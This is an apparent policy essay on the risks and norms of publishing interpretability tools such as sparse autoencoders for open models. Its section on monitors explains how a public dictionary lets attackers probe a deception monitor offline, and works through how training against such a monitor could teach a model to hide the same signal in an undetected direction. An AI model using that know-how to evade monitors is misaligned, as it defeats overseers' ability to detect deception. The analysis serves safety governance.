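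The available evidence suggests that these tools usually don't help people misuse models. SAEs have done worse than simple baselines in general tests of steering, so someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to choose them. Steering also makes a model's answers worse. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* describes steering the model to talk like a pirate while explaining the Andromeda Galaxy. At a strength of 0.6 most of the facts were still right, at 1 many were wrong, and at 1.4 all of them were. Someone who wanted accurate instructions for something dangerous would have the same difficulty. The Qwen Team also found that steering couldn't make a model reason correctly.

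Labels and websites might aid misuse more than the dictionaries themselves, because they let people with little training search for a feature in plain English. But a website's operator can block features and watch for abuse, and people who can run a large model with an SAE on their own machines probably have the skill to use other methods too. A study could settle whether an artifact helps with misuse by giving two similar groups the same model and a harmless stand-in for a forbidden task, and only one group the artifact.

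### Making models more capable

Tools that help people understand models may also help them build better ones. In the LessWrong post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) considered whether such research could speed up AI capabilities more than alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. They described three ways it could speed up capabilities: a researcher could find an insight that directly improves models, a finding could inspire someone else to improve them, or a tool could help developers test and correct their work faster.

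When Hobbhahn and Chan wrote, they knew of no attempt to make networks more interpretable that had also made them more capable. But they knew of two papers on capabilities whose authors confirmed that Anthropic's research on induction heads had been a core motivation. They also suspected that interpretability had done little for capabilities because its tools were weak. They argued that if interpretability becomes good enough to help much with safety, it will probably help about as much with capabilities.

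Hobbhahn and Chan weighed the risks against the benefits of publishing. More people can build on public work, newcomers can find it, and researchers take more care when they expect criticism. They concluded that no single answer fits all research, and recommended showing work with high potential to advance AI capabilities to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. They thought methods for detecting things in a model, such as probes, were less risky than fundamental insights.

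The researchers who were consulted disagreed. Neel Nanda opposed secrecy and thought that choosing what to study mattered more than deciding whether to publish it. Stephen Casper pointed out that many techniques for making networks more interpretable make them perform worse. If everyone could coordinate, Nate Soares would have preferred a large community that shared its results internally and promised not to use them to make models more capable.

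Readers were just as divided in the comments on Hobbhahn and Chan's post. One argued that publishing was bound to help interpretability more than capabilities, because so few people worked on interpretability by comparison. Another replied that safety and capabilities depend on the same understanding, and that nobody can tell in advance which insights will help one more than the other. A third thought that publishing Anthropic's research on transformer circuits had probably done harm, because improving models is easier than understanding them and attracts far more people.

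The blogger 1a3orn argues that tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them, as happened with cars and software libraries. If progress in interpretability came instead from one big insight, a small group could keep it secret with little loss. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could easily look inside their models and did so.

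Most of this dispute is about how much publishing speeds up safety work relative to work on dangerous models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adequate safety methods are 120 months away and dangerous models are 96 months away, which leaves 24 months of danger. The table shows how that gap changes if publishing speeds up the two kinds of work by different amounts.

| Safety work speeds up by | Capabilities speed up by | Safety methods ready after | Dangerous models after | Months of danger |
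|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 120 months | 96 months | 24 |
| 25% | 5% | 96 months | 91 months | 5 |
| 5% | 5% | 114 months | 91 months | 23 |
| 5% | 10% | 114 months | 87 months | 27 |

Publishing is clearly worthwhile in the second row and harmful in the last. The third row corresponds to the view that safety and capabilities advance together. In that case, publishing hardly changes how long the dangerous period lasts but makes it start sooner, so governments and other institutions have less time to prepare.

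The experiments in *Qwen-Scope* come closest to testing these views. The same suite was used for both safety training and general repairs, but the gains were mostly modest, which suggests that present tools don't speed up either kind of work very much. Publishing the SAEs adds only the gains to developers outside the Qwen Team, who have other ways to fix the same faults.

The clearest cases of interpretability improving models involve ideas rather than artifacts such as dictionaries. The two papers that concerned Hobbhahn and Chan drew on a finding about attention heads that could be used without a dictionary. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay by a Stanford researcher, credits long study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements" and adds that such analyses may be informal and improvised. A public dictionary could still lead someone to a similar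 finding. Hobbhahn and Chan expect a small number of publications to account for most of the effect, good or bad, so many harmless releases are only weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

### Revealing what a monitor looks for

A monitor checks a model's text or activations for signs of trouble while people are using the model. The Qwen Team suggests that researchers combine the team's public features with other methods to detect deception, hidden objectives and attempts to get around a model's restrictions. If a company builds a monitor on a public dictionary of features, anyone who learns which features the monitor uses can study how it would respond without using the company's service. Without the dictionary, an attacker would have to experiment on the live service, where the company might notice.

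This risk exists only where someone runs a monitor. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, developers don't normally see what people do with an open model on their own computers, so those people have no monitor to avoid. Businesses that offer an open model to customers are more exposed. They can protect themselves by training a private probe or SAE, although it may miss some of the same cases as a published one for the same concept.

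Attackers could also use open models to prepare attacks on closed ones. NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter notes that experiments on open weights can expose weaknesses in proprietary models, because the two share properties. Google's researchers encourage using SAEs to search for new jailbreaks, which could help both defenders and attackers. It is unknown whether SAEs for Gemma make it easier to find weaknesses in Gemini.

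Developers could do more damage to a monitor than attackers could. Hobbhahn and Chan worried that companies might train their models against public tools for detecting deception, which they called "leaking the alignment test set". The models could then pass those tests and still deceive people in ways the tests didn't cover. Hobbhahn and Chan recommended keeping some evaluations in reserve.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when an activation's score along the direction (0.6, 0.8) exceeds 1.8. The activation (1.2, 1.6) scores 2.0 and sets it off. If a developer penalises that score during training, the model might learn to stop deceiving. But it might also learn to store the same information as (1.6, −1.2), which has the same length and scores

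0.6 × 1.6 + 0.8 × (−1.2) = 0

The alarm then doesn't go off, even though the behaviour hasn't changed. The Qwen Team's penalty on features for Chinese works the same way. That penalty is harmless because anyone can check whether an answer contains Chinese text, but deception is harder to check for.

A developer can make this mistake with a private monitor too, but publishing a monitor adds the risk that many developers will train against it, some without intending to. Hobbhahn and Chan also mention that future AI systems may read about the methods people use to test them, and the labels and instructions for public suites are on the open web.

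### False confidence

An artifact can also cause harm when people use it with good intentions. A company might examine a model with a public dictionary, find nothing alarming and release it after fewer other tests. Goodfire acknowledges that its SAEs, like all current ones, capture only a fraction of a model's computation. Gemma Scope 2's SAEs are incomplete in the same way, but Google DeepMind (2025) said the release could help "trace potential risks across the entire 'brain' of the model".

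How much should a clean result reassure anyone? Suppose that one model in ten has a dangerous hidden behaviour and that an inspection finds it in 40 per cent of the models that have it, with no false alarms. The probability that a model with a clean result is dangerous is then

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9) = 0.0625

The inspection has reduced the probability that the model is unsafe from 10 to about 6 per cent. That is useful, but a company that treats the model as safe will still be wrong about one time in sixteen. The assumed detection rate of 40 per cent is roughly in line with the audits of Llama models with hidden behaviours.

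Outsiders also struggle to judge whether an inspection was done well. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues report in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field has no standard system for auditing its experiments. They cite two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that differences in method made them impossible to compare. A regulator who received only one of the two papers would not have known about the problem.

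The marginal risk here depends on what people would have done without the artifact. If they would have run the same other tests, even a weak extra inspection can only help. An inspection does harm when it replaces a better test or persuades someone to release a model they would otherwise have held back. No study of the public suites appears to have measured how often either happens.

### What have the releasers said?

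The Qwen Team is the most direct about the general problem, acknowledging that interpretability research "does not yet provide sufficient safeguards against misuse". It prohibits certain uses of its suite, *Qwen-Scope*, but doesn't estimate how much the suite adds to what people can do with Qwen's weights.

In 2024, Goodfire said it believed that publishing SAEs for the leading open models of the time would not meaningfully affect risks such as biological weapons or persuasion, because the models didn't seem capable enough. It reported no experiment to support this. It promised to track these risks and to develop safety evaluations as its work grew.

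For its hosted service, Goodfire removed about 30 per cent of the features in its SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5 per cent of those in its SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. These figures include dead features, so they don't show how many features the company considered harmful. Most of the harmful ones concerned graphic descriptions of crimes, which came from the chat data used in training. McGrath writes in *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* that the company also filtered user inputs and model outputs. Safety researchers could apply for access to the removed features.

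Such controls don't work on files that people have downloaded. Goodfire published the weights of both SAEs in January 2025 but didn't say in its announcement whether the SAEs include the features it had removed from its service. Its page for the 70B SAE directed users to that service for labels, which gave the company some influence over what people could find until Neuronpedia added its own automatic labels for the same SAE. A releaser's assessment of risk can therefore become outdated when someone else adds to the release.

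Google DeepMind's post for researchers recommends particular SAEs for steering but doesn't discuss misuse. The omission is understandable if the team thought the added risk was negligible, but readers can't tell whether it did or what evidence it had.

### Models with dangerous abilities

Goodfire's reasoning applies only while the underlying model is too weak to be dangerous. NTIA relied on a similar premise in 2024, when it wrote that no current model helped people with biological or chemical weapons more than open internet sources did. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* chapter concluded that the government should not restrict open weights. Models have become far more capable since then, so neither assessment is a safe guide to a new release.

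When a model is more dangerous, an artifact can add more harm, but its share of the total may not change. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people could misuse a model with the weights alone and 1,010 could do so with an artifact as well. If each misuse of a more dangerous model does 10,000 times as much harm, the harm added by the artifact also grows 10,000 times. But the weights still account for about 99 per cent of the total, so withholding the artifact would prevent only about 1 per cent of the harm if the developer released the model anyway.

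An artifact's added risk matters more if a developer has found a way to make open weights safer. NTIA mentions one possibility, weakening a model's ability to produce dangerous information before releasing it. If that worked so well that only 10 people could misuse the model with its weights alone, an artifact that helped another 10 would double the harm. The experiments on secret words give some reason for concern, although a simpler method did at least as well as the public SAE, and a word from a party game is very different from dangerous technical knowledge. A developer who relies on this kind of protection should test it with and without the artifact.

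Biological and cyber risks also differ in how much physical work an attack takes. NTIA points out that even with a model's help, making a pathogen requires materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so information may not be the main obstacle. A cyberattack has fewer physical steps. Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same tools. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. Anyone who publishes artifacts for a model with strong hacking abilities would need to check whether those assumptions still hold.

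## What norms should govern these releases?

Few rules apply specifically to interpretability artifacts. Publishers choose their own licences, and the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI models does not require developers to share such tools. The strongest case is for norms that take little effort to follow, such as documenting an artifact's errors and keeping old versions online. A misuse review is worthwhile mainly when a developer relies on safeguards that the artifact could help people remove. Requiring developers to release a suite of interpretability tools with every model is harder to justify while researchers disagree about which tools work.

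### Licences

Google and Alibaba took opposite approaches. McDougall and colleagues released the weights of Gemma Scope 2 under CC-BY-4.0, a standard licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell the material if they credit the source. They say they want to speed up research, but the licence doesn't limit users to research. Any other limits come from the Gemma models' separate terms or from ordinary law.

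*Qwen-Scope* bans the use of interpretability tools "to interfere with model capabilities" outside scientific research. It also bans producing and spreading harmful information that violates "public order, good morals, and socialist core values". Violators automatically lose permission to use the suite, and the project owner has the final say on how to interpret these terms. The phrase about socialist core values echoes China's 2023 rules for generative AI services, so Alibaba may have included part of the ban for legal reasons in China.

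According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the largest Qwen3.5 model is released under the Apache License 2.0, which has no comparable ban. Alibaba has therefore put tighter conditions on a tool for studying Qwen models than on the largest model in the series, even though someone who wants to do harm needs a model and can do without the tool.

It is also unclear how the ban relates to the licence. The *Qwen-Scope* download page puts the ban under "Caution" and separately names the licence as "qwen". A 2024 Alibaba Cloud agreement for Qwen models, reproduced in the catalogue ScanCode LicenseDB, grants a worldwide right to use, copy and adapt the material. If *Qwen-Scope* carries similar terms, a court might have to decide how far the warning on the download page narrows that right.

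### What does the Qwen ban cover?

To "interfere with" a model's capabilities could mean damaging them or merely changing them. If it covers any change, almost all steering outside research would break the terms. But Alibaba Cloud advertises the suite as a way to change a model's language or style, and says it can "improve" models as well as interpret them. A business that used the suite as advertised, to suppress stray Chinese text in an English product, might therefore break the terms.

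The part about harmful information is also ambiguous. It forbids people to "fabricate, generate, and disseminate" such information. Someone who generates harmful text and keeps it private does not break the rule if a violation requires all three. If one is enough, the ban could cover red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and even the Qwen Team's own safety experiment, in which language models wrote harmful requests as training examples. It is also unclear whether the exception for research applies to this part.

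The table shows how much the two readings differ. The narrow reading forbids only damaging a model's abilities and spreading harmful text, while the wide reading forbids any change to a model outside research and any generation of harmful text.

| Use of the suite | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers steer a model's writing style | Allowed | Allowed |
| A business suppresses Chinese in an English product | Allowed | Forbidden |
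| A security firm looks for jailbreaks and tells only its client | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A company writes harmful requests to train a safety filter | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Someone weakens refusals to get criminal instructions for private use | Possibly allowed | Forbidden |

The narrow reading may not cover the misuse that matters most, while the wide one covers ordinary product work and safety testing. The project owner decides which reading applies, so a cautious company can't be sure whether its work is covered without asking.

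Alibaba would have difficulty enforcing the ban because it can't see what people do with files on their own computers, and ending someone's permission doesn't delete their copy. It would have to discover the misuse, identify the person and go to court, perhaps in another country. A malicious user can also use a simpler steering method instead of the suite. The ban therefore mostly influences businesses and universities with lawyers, which are the users least likely to do serious harm.

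The ban could still help if someone used the suite to build a public website that produced illegal material, because Alibaba could cite it when asking the host to take the site down. A clearer ban would work better. It could name the forbidden acts, such as helping people make weapons, and expressly permit product development and security testing.

### What does the law require?

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code is voluntary, but CSET points out that companies have a strong incentive to sign, because regulators will presume that a company following the code complies with the Act. The European Commission says providers of models with systemic risk, meaning risk from the most advanced models, can rely on the code's safety and security chapter to meet their obligations.

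The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in full on the Future of Life Institute's page, does not require developers to publish SAEs or any other interpretability tool. It comes closest when it acknowledges that sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure can be efficient, and when it lists "offering tools for other actors to use" among possible safety measures. A developer could cite a published interpretability suite as one of those tools. But safety measures must be appropriate and withstand deliberate attack, and no study of the public suites appears to show that they reduce a systemic risk.

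The code does more to promote access for selected evaluators. Developers who sign it commit to giving qualified outside evaluators adequate access, which can include activations and gradients (numbers showing how small changes inside a model would affect its output). Publishing the weights is one accepted way to give access to evaluators who study a model after its launch. An open-weight developer has therefore met much of this commitment before it considers publishing a dictionary.

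Most models with public dictionaries are probably too small for these rules anyway. The AI Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model with 27 billion parameters would reach the threshold at

10²⁵ / (6 × 27 × 10⁹) ≈ 62 trillion tokens

That is a very large amount of text for a model of this size. The chapter's lead drafters assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and they wanted the Commission to keep the threshold from covering hundreds of models as training runs grow.

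California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, but not tools for studying those models.

Legislators have a good reason to wait, because voluntary norms are easier to change than laws when researchers change their minds. A law drafted in 2024 might well have required sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but within a year Google DeepMind had given them a lower priority because of poor results.

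### Should every major model come with artifacts?

If a developer released tools with each model, outsiders could study the model while people were still using it. They would also depend less on volunteers, whose dictionaries often cover only one layer. A public promise to release tools with every model would be a stronger signal of care than a single release.

A large company could afford to train a full suite of interpretability tools, but a university or small company might respond to the norm by not publishing its model. The norm would also need a definition of "major". Training compute is easy to measure, but downloads or user numbers would better identify the models that outsiders most need to understand.

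The best objection is that the norm would tie developers to one method. If ordinary neurons turn out to be good enough, a developer that trained thousands of SAEs to keep a promise would have wasted its money.

A more flexible norm would ask developers for what outsiders can't produce themselves. Anyone with enough computing power can train a dictionary, but the pretraining text is usually private. The Qwen Team drew on such text for its SAEs, using a sample that Alibaba Cloud puts at 0.5 billion tokens. With each token stored as a four-byte number, the sample would take up

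500,000,000 × 4 bytes = 2 gigabytes

Publishing it would cost almost nothing, and it would still be useful if researchers replaced SAEs with something else. Developers might refuse for reasons of copyright, privacy or competition. If they do, outsiders can work around the refusal for any open chat model by taking users' prompts from public datasets and having the model write the replies. McDougall and colleagues used this method for the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, with prompts from two datasets.

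Developers could also say at a model's launch whether they plan to publish tools for it. Volunteers could then decide right away whether to train their own. This would commit the developer to very little, and it would have been useful for Gemma 4.

### Documentation

A dictionary can fail without warning, so a user needs to know which version of the model it fits, what text it was trained on, how much of each activation it captures and how it compares with a simpler method. A developer already has most of this information when training ends, and writing it down takes far less work than producing the dictionary.

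The two large suites show why training details matter. McDougall and colleagues give the learning rate, batch size and how they phased in the sparsity penalty, which helps others imitate the training even without the same training text. The Qwen Team discloses in *Qwen-Scope* that it left out extremely large activations during training, which in two of its models come mostly from the first token of a text. Someone who finds a strange feature active at the start of every prompt now has a likely explanation.

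The *Qwen-Scope* download page says SAEs trained on a base model are usually reasonable for studying later versions of that model, but it gives no figures to support this. The first SAEs for Gemma 4 E4B failed completely when a user tried the same thing. If developers ran each SAE on a sample of chat text and published its reconstruction error, users would know whether the advice holds for the version they have.

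Comparisons with simpler methods take more work, because someone has to choose a task and run the experiment. But leaving them out can waste other people's time. A company considering SAEs for detecting harmful requests, for example, should know that ordinary probes did better when Google DeepMind compared the two on this task.

The main objection is that a long checklist would burden volunteers more than large companies. A volunteer's SAE for one layer needs only a short note giving the exact model version, the training text, the share of variation it captures and any known faults. Comparisons with other methods are more reasonable to expect from a developer that recommends its suite for a particular use.

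### Negative results

Publishing failures can prevent a lot of duplicated work. Suppose ten groups would each spend three months on an idea that doesn't work. If the first group publishes its failure before the other nine start, they could save up to 27 months of research in total.

Some developers of these tools already report what didn't work. Google DeepMind published its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and the Qwen Team described its failed attempt to steer models towards correct reasoning before explaining what worked better. Without the Qwen Team's account, other developers might have tried the approach that failed.

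A negative result may come from a flawed experiment. Some researchers say SAEs have done poorly at steering because people chose the wrong features. If so, a prominent negative result could persuade others to abandon a useful method. Publishing the code and the list of features reduces this risk, since others can then look for the mistake. Companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet about failures, so a norm of reporting them is most needed where a company has already promoted the tool publicly.

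### Reviewing a release for misuse

Computer security has an established way to handle dangerous knowledge. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately, gives the maker time to fix it, and then publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warn in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* against assuming that openness will work equally well for AI research. Publication can help attackers or defenders more, depending on whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, and whether defenders can find a fix and get people to adopt it.

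Delaying the release of an interpretability artifact helps against some threats more than others. If a public dictionary would show attackers how to get past a company's monitor, the publisher can warn the company and wait while it trains a new monitor. If the dictionary would help people weaken the safeguards of an open-weight model, waiting achieves little, because nobody can repair the copies people have already downloaded. The publisher then has to decide whether to release the dictionary at all.

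A review should therefore start with what the model can do. For a weak model, a paragraph on what the artifact adds to the weights is enough. For a model with strong abilities in hacking or biology, the developer should test whether the artifact makes it easier to remove the safeguards. Developers that follow the EU code already have to test their safety measures against attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, and those tests could also cover attacks that use the artifact.

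The best objection to such reviews is that they would nearly always find nothing, since simpler attacks already work well. Reviewers would come to treat them as a formality, and staff who want to publish would be judging their own work. This is a good argument against reviewing every artifact in depth. It is weaker when a developer claims to have made an open model safe by removing or hiding dangerous knowledge, because without a review, that claim would rest on tests that didn't use the dictionary.

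### Withholding labels

A publisher might release a dictionary but hold back the labels of features linked to weapons or deception. This keeps casual users from finding those features by searching labels and leaves the weights available to researchers.

Withholding labels offers weak protection, however, because they are cheap to replace. One set of SAEs for Qwen3.5-27B has about 5.2 million features, so withholding one label in a thousand would leave about 5,200 unlabeled. A single attempt at a label with a small model costs $0.0002, so writing the missing ones would cost about a dollar, plus the computing needed to find texts that activate those features. Worse, the gaps would show everyone which features the publisher considered dangerous.

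Withholding other labels at random would hide the pattern but make the suite less useful. Removing the features from the dictionary offers more protection, although someone could train a new dictionary or find a similar direction by comparing texts. Removal would also hinder safety researchers, who may need those features. Goodfire removed features from its hosted service but let safety researchers apply for access to them.

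Keeping the details of a monitor secret is more useful. A company can publish every label without revealing which features its own monitor uses. The EU code similarly lets companies omit details that would make safeguards less effective from the public summaries of their safety reports.

A delay makes sense when someone can use the time to prepare. For instance, if a bank's monitor relies on a feature, the publisher could hold back that feature's label for a month while the bank switches to a private probe.

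### Keeping old versions

Later researchers can repeat an experiment only if they can load the same dictionary, because a retrained one may have different features under the same numbers. Publishers should therefore give every version a permanent name and leave it online.

Many users depend on a single copy. Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b* page, part of the SAELens documentation, lists the SAEs for that model by their location in Qwen's Hugging Face repository. If Qwen deleted the files, programs that download them would stop working for new users. If Qwen replaced them with others under the same names, the programs might run normally but return different features, which would be harder to notice.

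Storage is cheap compared with training. One set for Qwen3.5-27B takes up about 107 gigabytes. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month, keeping it for a year would cost about $26, not counting downloads. A university library or public archive could hold a second copy.

If a faulty version stays online, a prominent warning and a link to the replacement remove most of the risk that people will keep using it. If a release turns out to make serious misuse easier, the publisher should withdraw it and explain why, although copies will remain in circulation.

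### Controlled access to closed models

These norms don't let outsiders inspect closed models such as Claude or GPT-6. The main alternative for those models is to give selected evaluators private access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of the non-profit evaluator METR had received access similar to that of employees. Anthropic compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports.

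The following month, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which specialises in reading models' internals. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Evaluators with such access can study systems that no public dictionary covers. During a pilot in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. That statement helps readers judge how much the secrecy matters, and other evaluators could include a similar one.

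Private review can also improve what a company tells the public. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of catastrophe from models that automate AI research. It published its original review and an updated one, with a list of the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report along similar lines.

Other arrangements leave the company with more control. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post about the results. OpenAI supplied the model's unedited reasoning and a version of the model that METR calls "railfree", but METR doesn't list activations among the things it received. There is no sign that OpenAI suppressed a finding, but METR had to disclose the arrangement so that readers could take it into account.

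The table compares this kind of access with open publication.

| | Published artifacts | Selected evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Mostly small and mid-sized open models | Closed models, including unreleased ones |
| Who can repeat a finding | Anyone with suitable hardware | Only people with similar access |
| Company's control over what users publish | Little or none | From narrow redactions to approval of the text |
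| Main security problem | Nobody can recall the files | Confidential information could leak |
| If the company loses interest | Existing copies still work | Access can end |

In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says outside assessments can confirm its safety claims, protect against blind spots and build trust. How much trust these assessments deserve depends on the evaluators' independence. METR's staff work at Anthropic by invitation, without the legal powers that bank examiners have. Under the EU code, evaluators aren't independent if they depend on the developer for money or management. Anthropic is an investor in Goodfire, so Goodfire would be an awkward choice to evaluate Claude. One of OpenAI's assessors raises a different concern, because an OpenAI competitor has invested in it.

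Publishing tools for open models works best when combined with private access to closed ones. Researchers can measure how often a method gives wrong answers on an open model, where outsiders can check the result. A trusted evaluator can then apply the same method to the closed model. Anthropic completed the first half of this when it released natural language autoencoders for Gemma and Llama. A useful norm would require any company that cites an internal tool as evidence that its closed model is safe to publish a version for an open model and let an outside evaluator repeat the test on the closed one.

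### The case for no special norm

One could also argue that artifacts need no norms of their own, because the decision to publish a model's weights determines most of the risk. On this view, developers and regulators would do better to examine that decision carefully than to divide their attention between the model and its artifacts. The EU code follows similar logic in its security rules, which don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights people can already download.

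Rules could also reduce the number of tools released. Publishing them is voluntary, and several laboratories have already moved staff to other methods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team expects a benefit of 10 from releasing dictionaries it has already trained, and that preparing the files takes effort equivalent to 6. The team will publish, but if a compulsory review adds 5 to the effort, it won't, even if outsiders would have gained 100. Volunteers are even easier to discourage, because someone who trains an explainer on a home computer has no legal department or laboratory for testing misuse.

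This is a strong argument against compulsory suites and routine in-depth reviews, but a weak one against documentation or permanent version names, which take a publisher perhaps a few hours and make the files more valuable to everyone else.

It also assumes that whoever approved releasing the weights knew what people would later be able to do with them. Artifacts often arrive months after the model, sometimes from a different organisation, and the developer may have judged the model safe because of protections that nobody had tested against a good dictionary. The later publisher is then the only one who can still prevent the added harm, and should at least tell the developer before releasing the files.
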